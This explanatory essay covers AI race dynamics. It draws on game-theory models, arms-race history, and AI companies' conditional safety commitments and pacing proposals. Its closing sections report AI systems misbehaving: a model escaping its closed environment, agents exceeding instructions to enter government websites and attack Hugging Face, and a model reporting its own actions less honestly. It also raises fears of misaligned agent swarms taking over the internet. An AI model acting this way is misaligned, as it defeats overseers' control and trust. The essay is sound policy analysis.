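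1. The developer wanted to keep the rival from winning and did not also want the prize for its own sake.
2. The last serious rival has gone.
3. The developer can see that the rival has gone, and the rival would need a long time to come back.
4. Nobody new can enter by stealing, copying or downloading the leading models.
5. Investors, staff and governments give the developer no separate reason to hurry.

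### Beating the rival or having the prize

The easiest way to judge a developer's motive is to ask what it would do if nobody else could build advanced AI. A rival's exit removes the reason to race only for developers whose payoffs resemble those of the assurance game, where waiting is the best choice if no rival is building. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is still the best choice even then.

Most developers probably have both motives. A company that fears a careless rival also wants the revenue, and a government that fears a foreign AI also wants one of its own. Such a developer would keep building after its rivals dropped out, but it would have much less reason to hurry. The lone firm in Lee and Wilde's patent race can take its time because the prize will still be there later. People can also keep hurrying out of habit after the reward for it is gone. Grace's blog, world spirit sock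 puppet, describes this difference between racing and being in a race.

### Why the last exit matters most

If China dropped out tomorrow, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would still be competing with each other. Advocates of racing often overlook this and talk as if there were one rival, usually China. Gan's model shows how much difference each exit might make. As before, the hurdle is how much danger one more month of delay must remove before a developer will accept the delay. The last row, for a developer with no rivals, follows from his formula, although his game has at least two players.

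| Developers | Hurdle (percent a month) | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the race (months) | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.5 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| 4 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| 3 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| 2 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

When one of five developers leaves, nothing changes, because the other four are still going as fast as the model allows. Going from three developers to two cuts research from 50% to 11% of computing power and lowers the risk by 22 percentage points. When the last rival leaves, the risk falls by another 47 points.

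With two developers, the contest for the prize accounts for 4.5 points of the 5.0% hurdle. Impatience and the danger each developer imposes on the other add 0.25 points each. When one of them leaves, the remaining developer gets the prize whenever it arrives and bears all the danger its own speed creates. A month's delay then has to add only enough safety to make up for getting the prize a month later. That hurdle is 0.25%, the same as three developers would face under a common rule.

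These figures assume that, at a given speed, the industry as a whole is equally dangerous however many developers it has. If each developer instead adds its own danger, an exit helps mainly by removing one source of it. Going from three developers to two lowers the hurdle only from 8.3% to 7.5%, so the remaining two hardly slow down. At an unchanged speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 60%, and interpolating between Gan's results suggests that the slight slowdown would lower it further, to about 55%. With only one developer, the risk would be about 4%.

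In both versions, the remaining developers keep only the computing power they already had. A real company that failed would probably sell its chips to its rivals, and its researchers would go to work for them. The survivors would then have less reason to hurry, but more chips and researchers with which to do so. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, where fewer firms share the same resources, the weaker reason to hurry outweighs the gain in resources per firm.

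### Exits that don't last

A rival's exit changes a developer's behaviour only if the developer believes the rival has left. Dissolving a research team and selling data centres makes an exit visible, but a company that announces a pause may still be training models in secret, and it keeps everything it needs to start again. If its computing power kept growing during the pause, it could catch up faster than before, as in Gan's calculation for two countries. A rival that stopped for lack of chips could return as soon as a government changed its export rules.

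New rivals can also enter the race. Someone who steals the leading model's weights starts level with the leader without having spent anything on the race. Someone who downloads the best open model starts as far behind as that model is, which in late 2026 was a matter of months. The leader's safety margin is therefore its lead over the best model a newcomer could get, which may be much smaller than its lead over any current competitor. If a developer had just published its own weights, it could still have reason to hurry even after every competitor quit.

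A lone developer can reduce this danger by guarding its models better, which also gives it more time. A newcomer that stole a model would still need computing power to improve it, and large data centres are hard to hide. So entry seems easiest for an established company or a state that already has chips, and much harder for a small group with only a stolen model.

### Other reasons to hurry

Investors want their money back sooner rather than later, even from a monopoly. In Gan's formula their impatience is the monthly discount rate, which he sets at 0.25%, or about 3% a year. A lone developer keeps slowing down until another month of delay would remove no more danger than that rate. One can therefore read off from his other results what a less patient developer would do:

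| Discount rate of a lone developer | Computing power spent on capability research | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% a month (3% a year) | 0.06% | 6% |
| 0.75% a month (9% a year) | 0.33% | 12% |
| 2.75% a month (39% a year) | 3.1% | 33% |
| 5.0% a month (82% a year) | 11% | 53% |

A developer with no rivals that discounts the future at 9% a year, which is not unusual for an ordinary company, would accept twice the risk that it would at 3%. But its discount rate would have to exceed 80% a year for it to behave as recklessly as two racing developers. Impatience alone is therefore a weaker motive than competition in this model. It would be stronger in a company that had borrowed heavily and would go bankrupt without a new product, or under a president who wanted results before an election.

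Governments might also want AI quickly for reasons unrelated to other developers, such as a war or an epidemic. Researchers may want to see whether their ideas work. Gan's model leaves out both motives, along with the revenue a company earns from customers during the race.

### Spending a lead on safety

A developer with a large enough lead can slow down even if its rivals don't drop out. For example, a developer that is six months ahead can stop improving its models for four months and still be two months ahead, if its follower progresses at the normal rate. In general, a leader can pause for (L − m)/s months, where L is its lead in months, m is the margin it wants to keep, and s is the number of months of normal progress its follower makes each month.

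Copying raises s, since a follower learning from the leader's existing models can advance faster than the leader did. If the follower makes 1.5 months of progress every month, the leader can pause for only about 2.7 months. If the follower goes twice as fast as normal, the pause shrinks to two months. A follower short of chips may go slower than normal, which would let the leader pause for longer.

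Under Gan's assumptions about safety research, four months of learning at the usual rate would make the leader's later systems about 29% less dangerous at each level of capability. If the leader had stopped capability research, it could also move the freed computing power to safety. Raising safety's share from 5% to 55% would make learning about 2.2 times as fast and increase the reduction in danger to 52%. The leader's existing systems would still pose some risk to it, and its follower's systems would be no safer unless the follower adopted the new methods.

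Whether a leader would make this trade depends on how much it values its lead. The leader in Armstrong's model makes it, and the leader in Fudenberg and colleagues' 1983 model of a patent race also slows down once its follower is far enough behind. Anthropic's recent delay of its next training run could be a modest real example.

In Gan's model, every month of lead improves a developer's odds of winning the prize. A developer six months ahead of a single rival has a 61% chance, and one two months ahead has a 54% chance. Because the prize is worth three times the developer's other stake, giving up four months of lead lowers its expected payoff, assuming no catastrophe, by nearly 9%. It would accept such a pause only if everyone's chance of avoiding catastrophe rose by about a tenth, say from 50% to 55%. That improvement is easy to achieve if the danger is high and safety research works as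 well as Gan assumes, but hard to achieve in the eyes of a leader who thinks the danger is a few percent.

A company that is ahead also faces practical obstacles to slowing down. It can't see its rivals' internal models, so it may not know that it is six months ahead. Even if it knows, an American company that is six months ahead of China but only a month ahead of the next American company can't slow down for six months by itself, because the other American company could overtake it. The US government would have to slow all the American companies together.

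So theory alone doesn't settle what leaders do when competition eases. Past arms programmes offer some evidence, since several governments have learned that a rival was weaker than they had feared.

### The Manhattan Project after Germany

Fear of a German atomic bomb drove the early American and British bomb projects. In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton, who ran the American project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". He had no intelligence to support this warning. Wellerstein (2015) points out in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?* that Compton assumed German scientists were as capable as American ones, and that the fear also served his aim of speeding up the American project.

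Germany was deciding at about that time not to make a bomb a priority. Its officials thought that the effort would be immense and that nobody else was likely to succeed either. They therefore felt no need to hurry, although the size of the effort would probably have put them off anyway.

The Allies were slow to learn that Germany was not on course to build an atomic bomb. British intelligence had concluded this by the end of 1943. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely, but wrote that "we cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion" while any doubt remained. In February the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, told members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy, and by June he was describing that race to them in the past tense.

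In November 1944 an Allied scientific mission found German research papers in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific leader, concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. He later called the evidence "irrefutable", according to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, though Wellerstein says even Goudsmit wasn't sure at the time. Groves seems to have remained unconvinced until the spring of 1945, when the Allies had seized the German scientists and their materials. Germany surrendered in May. The Americans tested their first bomb in July and dropped two on Japan in August.

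The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, because the German threat had gone. In *Rotblat Account*, he writes that he had joined to deter Hitler from using an atomic bomb. In March 1944 he heard Groves say over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then fighting Germany as allies. When it became clear late that year that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

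Rotblat asked himself why others with the same motive had stayed. The reason he heard most often was curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Some believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some thought leaving would harm their careers. He adds that most of the scientists had no moral qualms. He says he can't be sure he would act differently if a similar situation arose.

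Few others at Los Alamos asked whether to go on, according to the physics magazine CERN Courier, although it was common knowledge that Japan lacked the resources to build a bomb. Richard Feynman, who worked there, told the BBC decades later that he had joined because of the Germans and that it had never crossed his mind to reconsider after Germany was defeated.

Almost none of the conditions under which the reason to race would lapse were met. The Americans could not be certain that Germany was out of the race until they had occupied it. Groves already had another rival in mind, the scientists had their own reasons to finish, and the government had a war to end. The war matters most, because it gave the government a use for the bomb whether or not anyone else had one. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw wartime research, had told President Roosevelt in 1943 that the programme's emphasis would shift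 if the target were Japan instead of Germany.

The change of purpose was gradual, and people disagreed about when it happened. Groves later implied that Japan had been the target all along. IEER's *always the target* argues instead that the bomb's makers were focused on Germany until late 1944. If Groves was right, the German threat was the scientists' reason for racing but never quite the government's. The end of that threat would then show little about what happens when a government loses its reason to race, and more about how a project can recruit people for one purpose and continue for another.

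Wellerstein also points out that uncertainty about a German bomb was useful to Groves, who wanted to keep going. A German bomb would have been so terrible that even a small chance of one could justify almost anything. The same argument works in any race where the rival is hard to observe. An AI developer can say that a hidden rival might be close, and nobody can prove it wrong without access to the rival's laboratories.

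### The missile gap that wasn't there

John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. His Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, says in an interview kept by the National Security Archive that he learned this was wrong after about three weeks in office. He says the Air Force had believed the Soviets were ahead, and a senator passed its report to Kennedy.

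The evidence became much firmer that year. The *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21* (1961), which the State Department has since published, put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers able to fire a missile at the United States and projected 75 to 125 by mid-1963. The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented, estimating about 50 launchers already and 250 by mid-1963, partly because he thought the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy implied a larger force. A later estimate, also published by the department, put the number at 105 to 120 in October 1963, so the majority's forecast had been about right.

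The United States kept building missiles. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, written at about the time of the new estimate, proposed increasing the number of intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles from 122 in 1961 to 1,887 in 1967. About a thousand would be Air Force Minuteman missiles, mostly in hardened silos, and 656 would be Polaris missiles on submarines. McNamara's *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967) reported a force of 1,000 Minuteman and 656 Polaris launchers, so the government had carried out the plan almost exactly, regardless of what it had learned in between.

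McNamara wanted to limit the American missile buildup. His memorandum argued against the 3,569 missiles the armed services wanted by 1967. He rejected a force big enough to disarm the Soviet Union in a first strike, partly because it might provoke an arms race. He also calculated that the services' larger force would destroy no more of Soviet industry than his own, with both destroying 79% in his middle case for 1967. The services' force would do better against military targets, destroying 25% of hardened missile sites compared with 7% for his.

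Kennedy followed McNamara, although Kennedy's staff thought McNamara's numbers were too high. Carl Kaysen, then deputy national security adviser, recalls in WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that he and his colleagues judged them at least twice as large as necessary. They thought 500 or 600 land-based missiles and half to two thirds of the submarines would be enough, partly because the estimate of Soviet forces had just fallen sharply.

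Kaysen says politics had much to do with it. The president had promised to close a gap, Democrats in Congress had repeated the promise, and the Air Force still did not accept the lower estimates. McGeorge Bundy, Kaysen's superior, went further. In a book quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Assured Destruction* (2011), he wrote that McNamara had chosen 1,000 as "a number that Congress would find acceptably large" and could not have shown that the country needed that many. The alternatives under consideration ranged from 2,400 to 10,000.

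McNamara gave a different explanation in another interview at the National Security Archive. Designing, buying and deploying a missile force took about seven years, so he had to plan for what the Soviet Union could have by then. The Soviet Union built less than it could have, so the United States ended up with more than it needed. He thought this surplus eventually spurred the Soviet Union into a huge build-up. Michael Krepon, who wrote the Arms Control Wonk article, lists other possible causes, including paranoia and pressure from Soviet interest groups. Some American hawks believed Moscow was preparing to win a nuclear war.

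The seven-year explanation is only partly convincing, because McNamara's memorandum contains a reason to wait. He was expanding the factories to make more than 60 Minuteman missiles a month, and new missiles would be ready about 26 months after an order. If the Soviet Union built far more than expected, he wrote, the United States would find out in time to respond. With that much warning, he could have bought fewer missiles at first. AI developers face a similar choice when they order data centres years in advance. They can plan for everything a rival might do, or for what it is likely to do while keeping the ability to catch up.

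The Soviet Union was behind but had not dropped out, so this history is a weaker test than it may appear. It bears on whether a government that discovers it has a large lead will use it to slow down. Kennedy's government didn't, although it might have built even more missiles if the gap had been real. The news probably helped McNamara resist the Air Force, and 1,887 missiles is considerably fewer than 3,569.

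### Giving up biological weapons

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and confine its research to defence. He extended the decision to toxins the following February, and the army destroyed its stocks over the next few years. Nixon did not wait for the Soviet Union to do the same, and American intelligence knew little about what the Soviets had.

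His government had concluded that the weapons were not worth having. They were slow and unpredictable, and the United States could already deter a biological attack by threatening a nuclear one. American research might also show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction, which would leave the United States worse off. A Soviet lead in such weapons would therefore do the United States little harm, so it had little to gain from racing even though its rival remained.

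In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the weapons but did not provide for inspections. Within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that came to employ tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

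The American exit was about as visible as it could be. The president announced it, the army destroyed the weapons, and scientists at the main laboratory turned to other work. Yet many people in the Soviet programme thought it was a trick. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he believed in a secret American programme until he visited the supposed sites in December 1991 and found nothing. Others in Moscow may have believed the Americans and seen a chance to get ahead in a weapon that nobody else was building, which would mean that Soviet leaders had wanted the advantage all along. Either explanation would account for the Soviet programme continuing.

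The American half of the story is encouraging for AI only if governments come to think that advanced AI is not worth having first, either because a lead brings little benefit or because the danger offsets the gain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue for something like this. Few officials in Washington or Beijing seem to agree, and a technology that earns money and promises military power is much harder to dismiss than biological weapons.

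The Soviet case gives reason to doubt that one side's restraint will spread, since publicly destroying an entire arsenal did not convince Moscow. A developer that stops in order to persuade its rival to stop needs the rival to believe it. This matters less to a developer that stops because it no longer sees a point in racing, since it loses little if the rival carries on.

### How far three cases can go

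Two of these programmes continued after the threat that had justified them shrank or vanished, so losing the stated reason for racing does not reliably end a race. The third ended while its rival was growing, so a race can also end without the rival dropping out. One good example is enough to establish each point, but examples picked this way can't show how often leaders slow down, however many we collect. Historians write about arms programmes that grew huge or ended dramatically, and a government that quietly cut a budget after learning that its rival was weak would leave much less of a record.

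All three were also military programmes with one customer. An AI company has to answer to investors and can sell what it builds, which gives it more reasons to carry on alone than the Manhattan Project had. But it can also go bankrupt, and if its rivals leave, it can keep earning money from its existing models, whereas a half-finished bomb was useless.

The largest difference may be who would suffer from haste. The scientists at Los Alamos and the builders of missiles expected their weapons to kill other people, so slowing down once the rival was out of the way would have made them little safer. If AI developers are right that a hurried system could destroy them too, a developer with no rivals left would have a reason to slow down that Groves never had.

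## How do companies' own commitments depend on what rivals do?

A developer that races only because of its rivals should be willing to promise that it will slow down if they do. Several AI companies have made roughly this promise in writing, and some have also reserved the right to relax their precautions if a rival is careless. The exact wording of these conditions matters because the company has to find out what its rivals are doing and decide whether the condition applies.

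### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, when it was still a nonprofit laboratory. It worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for precautions, so it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

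Under a promise to drop out and help the leader once a trigger is reached, a rival's progress becomes a reason to stop racing instead of a reason to speed up. In Armstrong's model, this corresponds to zero enmity, where developers don't care who wins and therefore take every precaution. But if several developers made the same promise and still cared who won, they would have more reason to hurry before the trigger, because whoever was ahead at that point would get the others' help.

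OpenAI has promised that if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. But OpenAI left almost everything to its own judgment, including whether the other project shares its values and how close it is to success. The promise also doesn't apply while OpenAI thinks the two are level. Anthropic expects extremely capable AI within a few years and gets better safety grades than OpenAI, so one could argue that the promise will soon apply to Anthropic. OpenAI could answer that it is just as close to AGI itself.

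On 26 April 2026, OpenAI published a new statement of its aims, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). The journalist Desmarais (2026) compared it with the Charter in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* and found no mention of stepping aside. The new text instead describes working with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". That could apply even if OpenAI were in the lead, but Desmarais quotes no test for when a problem is serious enough.

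The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June. A rival that had counted on OpenAI's promise could no longer tell whether it held.

### When a rival is less careful

Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, has allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI may do so only if it judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

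The reasoning makes most sense for misuse, because stricter filters on OpenAI's model prevent less harm if criminals can already get help with a weapon from a rival's model. It makes less sense for loss of control, because a second system that its developer can't control is dangerous whether or not the first one exists.

Two companies with this rule couldn't keep lowering each other's standards, since neither may go below the other. But one careless developer without such a rule could lead everyone else to lower their standards to just above its own. Outsiders can observe the trigger fairly easily because releases are public, although they may disagree about which safeguards are comparable.

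### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models beyond certain capability levels without stricter safeguards. On 24 February 2026 it replaced this with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic said of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

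The old promise also had an exception. A footnote in the 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate. The 2026 change made Anthropic's commitments depend on rivals' safeguards as a general rule.

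In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. Its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. For biological weapons, for example, its models passed the quick tests, but longer studies remained inconclusive. The political climate had also turned against regulation. Finally, some safeguards for more advanced models, such as security against the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND had called that level of security "currently not possible".

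The third reason justifies replacing a promise that the company couldn't keep because it couldn't build good enough safeguards. It doesn't by itself justify going ahead without those safeguards, since a company that can't secure a model can still decline to build it. Anthropic justifies going ahead with an argument about its competitors.

An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), in force from 2 April, sets out what the company will do in different competitive situations. Two of these situations involve "highly capable" models. Anthropic considers its models highly capable if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It also considers them highly capable if the rate of AI progress has doubled, or is expected to, and automated research is plausibly responsible for much of the increase.

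Anthropic promises that if it has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". This is the trade described in the previous section, in which a leader gives up lead time for safety.

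If Anthropic instead has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk, it promises to contain it at least as well and to delay until it can. It also promises to make a significant effort to match any single safeguard that works better than its own and would cost it no more than it cost the competitor, though it would not necessarily delay a model to do so.

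The written promises compare as follows:

| Promise | Trigger | Response | Left to the company's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, April 2018 | A careful project nears AGI first | Stop competing and help | The project's values, care and chances |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May relax safeguards, but must stay stricter than the rival | Whether this adds much danger |
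| Anthropic's policy, 2026 | Anthropic alone has or nears a highly capable model | Delay until it contains the risk or loses its lead | The size of its lead and the strength of its safety case |
| Anthropic's policy, 2026 | Every competitor at that level has contained the risk | Match or exceed them, delaying if necessary | How safe the competitors are |
| Anthropic's policy, 2026 | Neither of these | "Strongly consider" pausing | Everything |

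The last row matters most, because both of Anthropic's promises to delay require good evidence about its competitors, and competitors hide their best models. If Anthropic doesn't know how close or how careful they are, neither promise binds it. The company admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies. It could instead promise to delay unless it had clear evidence that a careless competitor was close, so that it would delay when it was unsure.

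Anthropic seems to have been in this gap in November 2026. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, it said it had met its threshold for accelerated progress because of what it expected from future models. That satisfies roughly half of the condition for a leader. But Amodei himself says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that nobody else would soon reach the same point. It also could not easily say that every competitor had contained the risk, because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face a few months earlier.

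Version 3.1 added the sentence about strongly considering a pause in other cases. Anthropic (2026) describes it as a clarification, since the company had always been free to pause. Versions 3.2 and 3.3, from April and May, dealt with outside review, biological weapons and the timing of risk reports. Anthropic's summaries list no change to the promises about competitors.

### Whether one company's pause helps

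Anthropic defends conditional promises by arguing that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one developer paused to build safeguards while others went ahead without them, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company says this situation hasn't arisen yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

Suppose two developers have an even chance of building advanced AI first, and only the winner's system can cause a disaster. The careful developer's system would cause one 20% of the time and its rival's 40% of the time, so the overall risk is 30%. If the careful developer drops out, the risk rises to 40% unless the rival uses the lack of competition to be more careful. Dropping out lowers the overall risk only if the rival cuts its own risk below 30%.

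In Gan's model, by contrast, one developer's restraint makes the world safer, because all three developers are equally dangerous at a given speed and each adds to the total danger. Anthropic's argument therefore depends on most of the danger coming from whichever developer wins the race, and on Anthropic being considerably more careful than its competitors, which a company is poorly placed to judge about itself.

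The statistician Olle Häggström rejects making restraint conditional on what rivals do. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he argues that anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so. He supports a proposal called SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Scott Alexander has argued against SURA, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, have criticised Alexander's argument.

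Häggström's principle is harder to apply than it sounds, because a company can delay a disaster by stopping only if its rivals don't cause it just as soon. The principle is most convincing for the leading company, whose pause holds back the most advanced system until a rival catches up. If a company that is behind stopped, nearly all the benefit would have to come from raising awareness. A company that gave up a large business because it thought the work too dangerous would get more attention from governments than another essay about the danger, though nobody has tested how governments would respond.

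In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic, by racing to superintelligence in order to lead a race to the top on safety, draws its rivals into both races. He thinks even Anthropic's safety standards are far too low, and anyone who agrees will find this a bad trade. In the example above, the careful developer's presence may be one reason the other developer runs a 40% risk.

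### Promises to stop if everyone stops

Protesters have asked company leaders for a simpler promise. In September 2025 Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices to get its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would hold back new frontier models if the other major developers did the same. When an interviewer at Davos asked Hassabis in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined, he said he thought so. Marchers in San Francisco later asked the heads of other AI companies for a similar commitment.

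A promise to pause only if every competitor agrees, including the Chinese ones, requires nothing until they do. It still has some value, because a leader who refused to make it would be admitting to wanting to win, and not just to fearing a rival. If every leader made it, they could no longer blame each other's unwillingness for not pausing, and the dispute would move to how to verify a pause.

Some protesters now ask for more than a conditional pledge. Nolan reported that more than 100 people gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading in November 2026 and called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors.

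Amodei has made one promise that doesn't mention rivals. He wrote that he believes AI can be built safely and "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Taken literally, this goes further than Anthropic's policy, under which the company might continue because others would. But the promise takes effect only if the company's leaders change their minds, and outsiders couldn't tell whether they had.

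### Amodei's plan and the first replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the attack on Hugging Face had shown him what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that such a swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, and he thought an extra year or two for safety research would greatly reduce the danger.

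Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would host embedded outside evaluators. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, there would be coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as their compliance could be verified. Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first step. That commitment was unconditional, but any agreed limit on the company's speed depended on others.

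That order is sensible, since nobody can tie their speed to a rival's without some way to observe it. It also meant that rivals could endorse the plan without giving up much. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, described the heads of several of the largest AI companies backing the call. According to Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's Nadella agreed within hours. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells chips to all of them, dissented, and Washington then called the idea a hoax.

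The federal government took a different approach. On 29 September, the day AI executives were due to meet President Trump, it announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Gan points out, the Accord leaves the reward for speed unchanged. It also gives no company a reason to slow down when another does.

### The lawsuit over slowing down

The second step of Amodei's plan could violate antitrust law, which can prohibit competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, even if each has a good reason for the limit. Amodei wrote that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

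Six days after his essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they claimed that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work needn't wait for one. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about an exemption, and most opposed a formal one but welcomed guidance from regulators.

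American law is generally more lenient toward competitors who independently decide to do the same thing than toward competitors who agree to do it. A company therefore takes less legal risk by slowing down alone and waiting to see who follows than by signing a promise to slow down if its rivals sign too. But a signed promise would work better, because no company would have to go first. Even if the lawsuit fails, the threat of another gives companies a reason, or an excuse, to keep their promises vague.

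### Proposals for a speed limit

In his November essay, Amodei proposed leaving the decision to lawmakers. He called for embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI's improvement of itself. Frontier companies would also have to assess a model's risks when they start training it or using it internally, and government agencies or licensed testers could block its training or release. Further thresholds would block more capable models unless safety had improved to match. Amodei still wants coordination with China, and in a footnote he welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents.

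Amodei suggested a legal speed limit that would make companies wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Acting alone, Anthropic will try a shorter wait of 14 days. During that time it may still use the new model for safety and security work, and presumably its older models for anything.

Häggström calculates that if humanity is six generations of Claude away from losing control, and no progress happens during each wait, waiting 14 days per generation would add 84 days. On the same assumptions, the proposed legal wait would add 12 to 18 months. Both figures are high estimates, because researchers can keep making progress with older models. Still, the wait Anthropic has adopted alone appears to be only about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one it thinks everyone should adopt.

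On 30 November, the day of Amodei's essay, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman used OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* to call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that laboratories would agree on these limits and would need safeguards before each increase in capability. OpenAI had promised in its Charter to stop for a rival that deserved to win, but under the new proposal every developer would stop at the same point, whoever was ahead.

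### A limit that companies could measure

Companies need a common measure to set a shared limit. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Companies can calculate perplexity before the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

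Pachocki also published OpenAI's results over time. He acknowledged that this showed competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer replied with his company's figures. Under the arrangement described in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), laboratories would each commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone.

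Kaplan offered to collaborate but saw drawbacks in using perplexity as a limit. Perplexity leaves out much of what makes a model capable, and companies could game it. A cap would also push them towards reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn by trial and error to solve problems and write code. A company could stay under the limit and still build a much stronger model.

*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, a study by Ivanov, suggests how much such a cap would slow progress. Ivanov compared open models whose underlying versions predicted text equally well. Newer ones still gained capability about 52% as fast as the best open models did overall (range 35 to 75%). If a cap slowed progress to those rates, a year's worth would take about 23 months (range 16 to 34). Ivanov treats a halving of speed as the most that a cap could achieve, since companies would move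 researchers and chips into the methods that remained unlimited. He isn't sure that the result carries over to closed models.

These commitments would be easier to check than most promises, because an embedded evaluator could run each company's model on the same hidden text and report a single number without revealing how the model was built. Someone would still have to decide whether safeguards had reached the next milestone, and as Kaplan describes it, each company would make its own commitment.

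### Has any company slowed down because another did?

OpenAI slowed down before Amodei asked anyone to. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training in August 2026 and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped the closed environment it was running in. In late September, OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions and entered government websites. The company said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026).

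On 28 September OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had become more persistent but did worse than before on tests of whether it reported its actions honestly and stayed within what users had authorised, according to *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (吕, 2026). On the same day, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5, which was faster than its predecessor at the same price.

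Sonnet was a mid-range model, and Anthropic added new protections against misuse, so the release didn't break any promise. But there was little sign that day that one company's restraint would lead directly to another's. Both companies released new flagship models in November.

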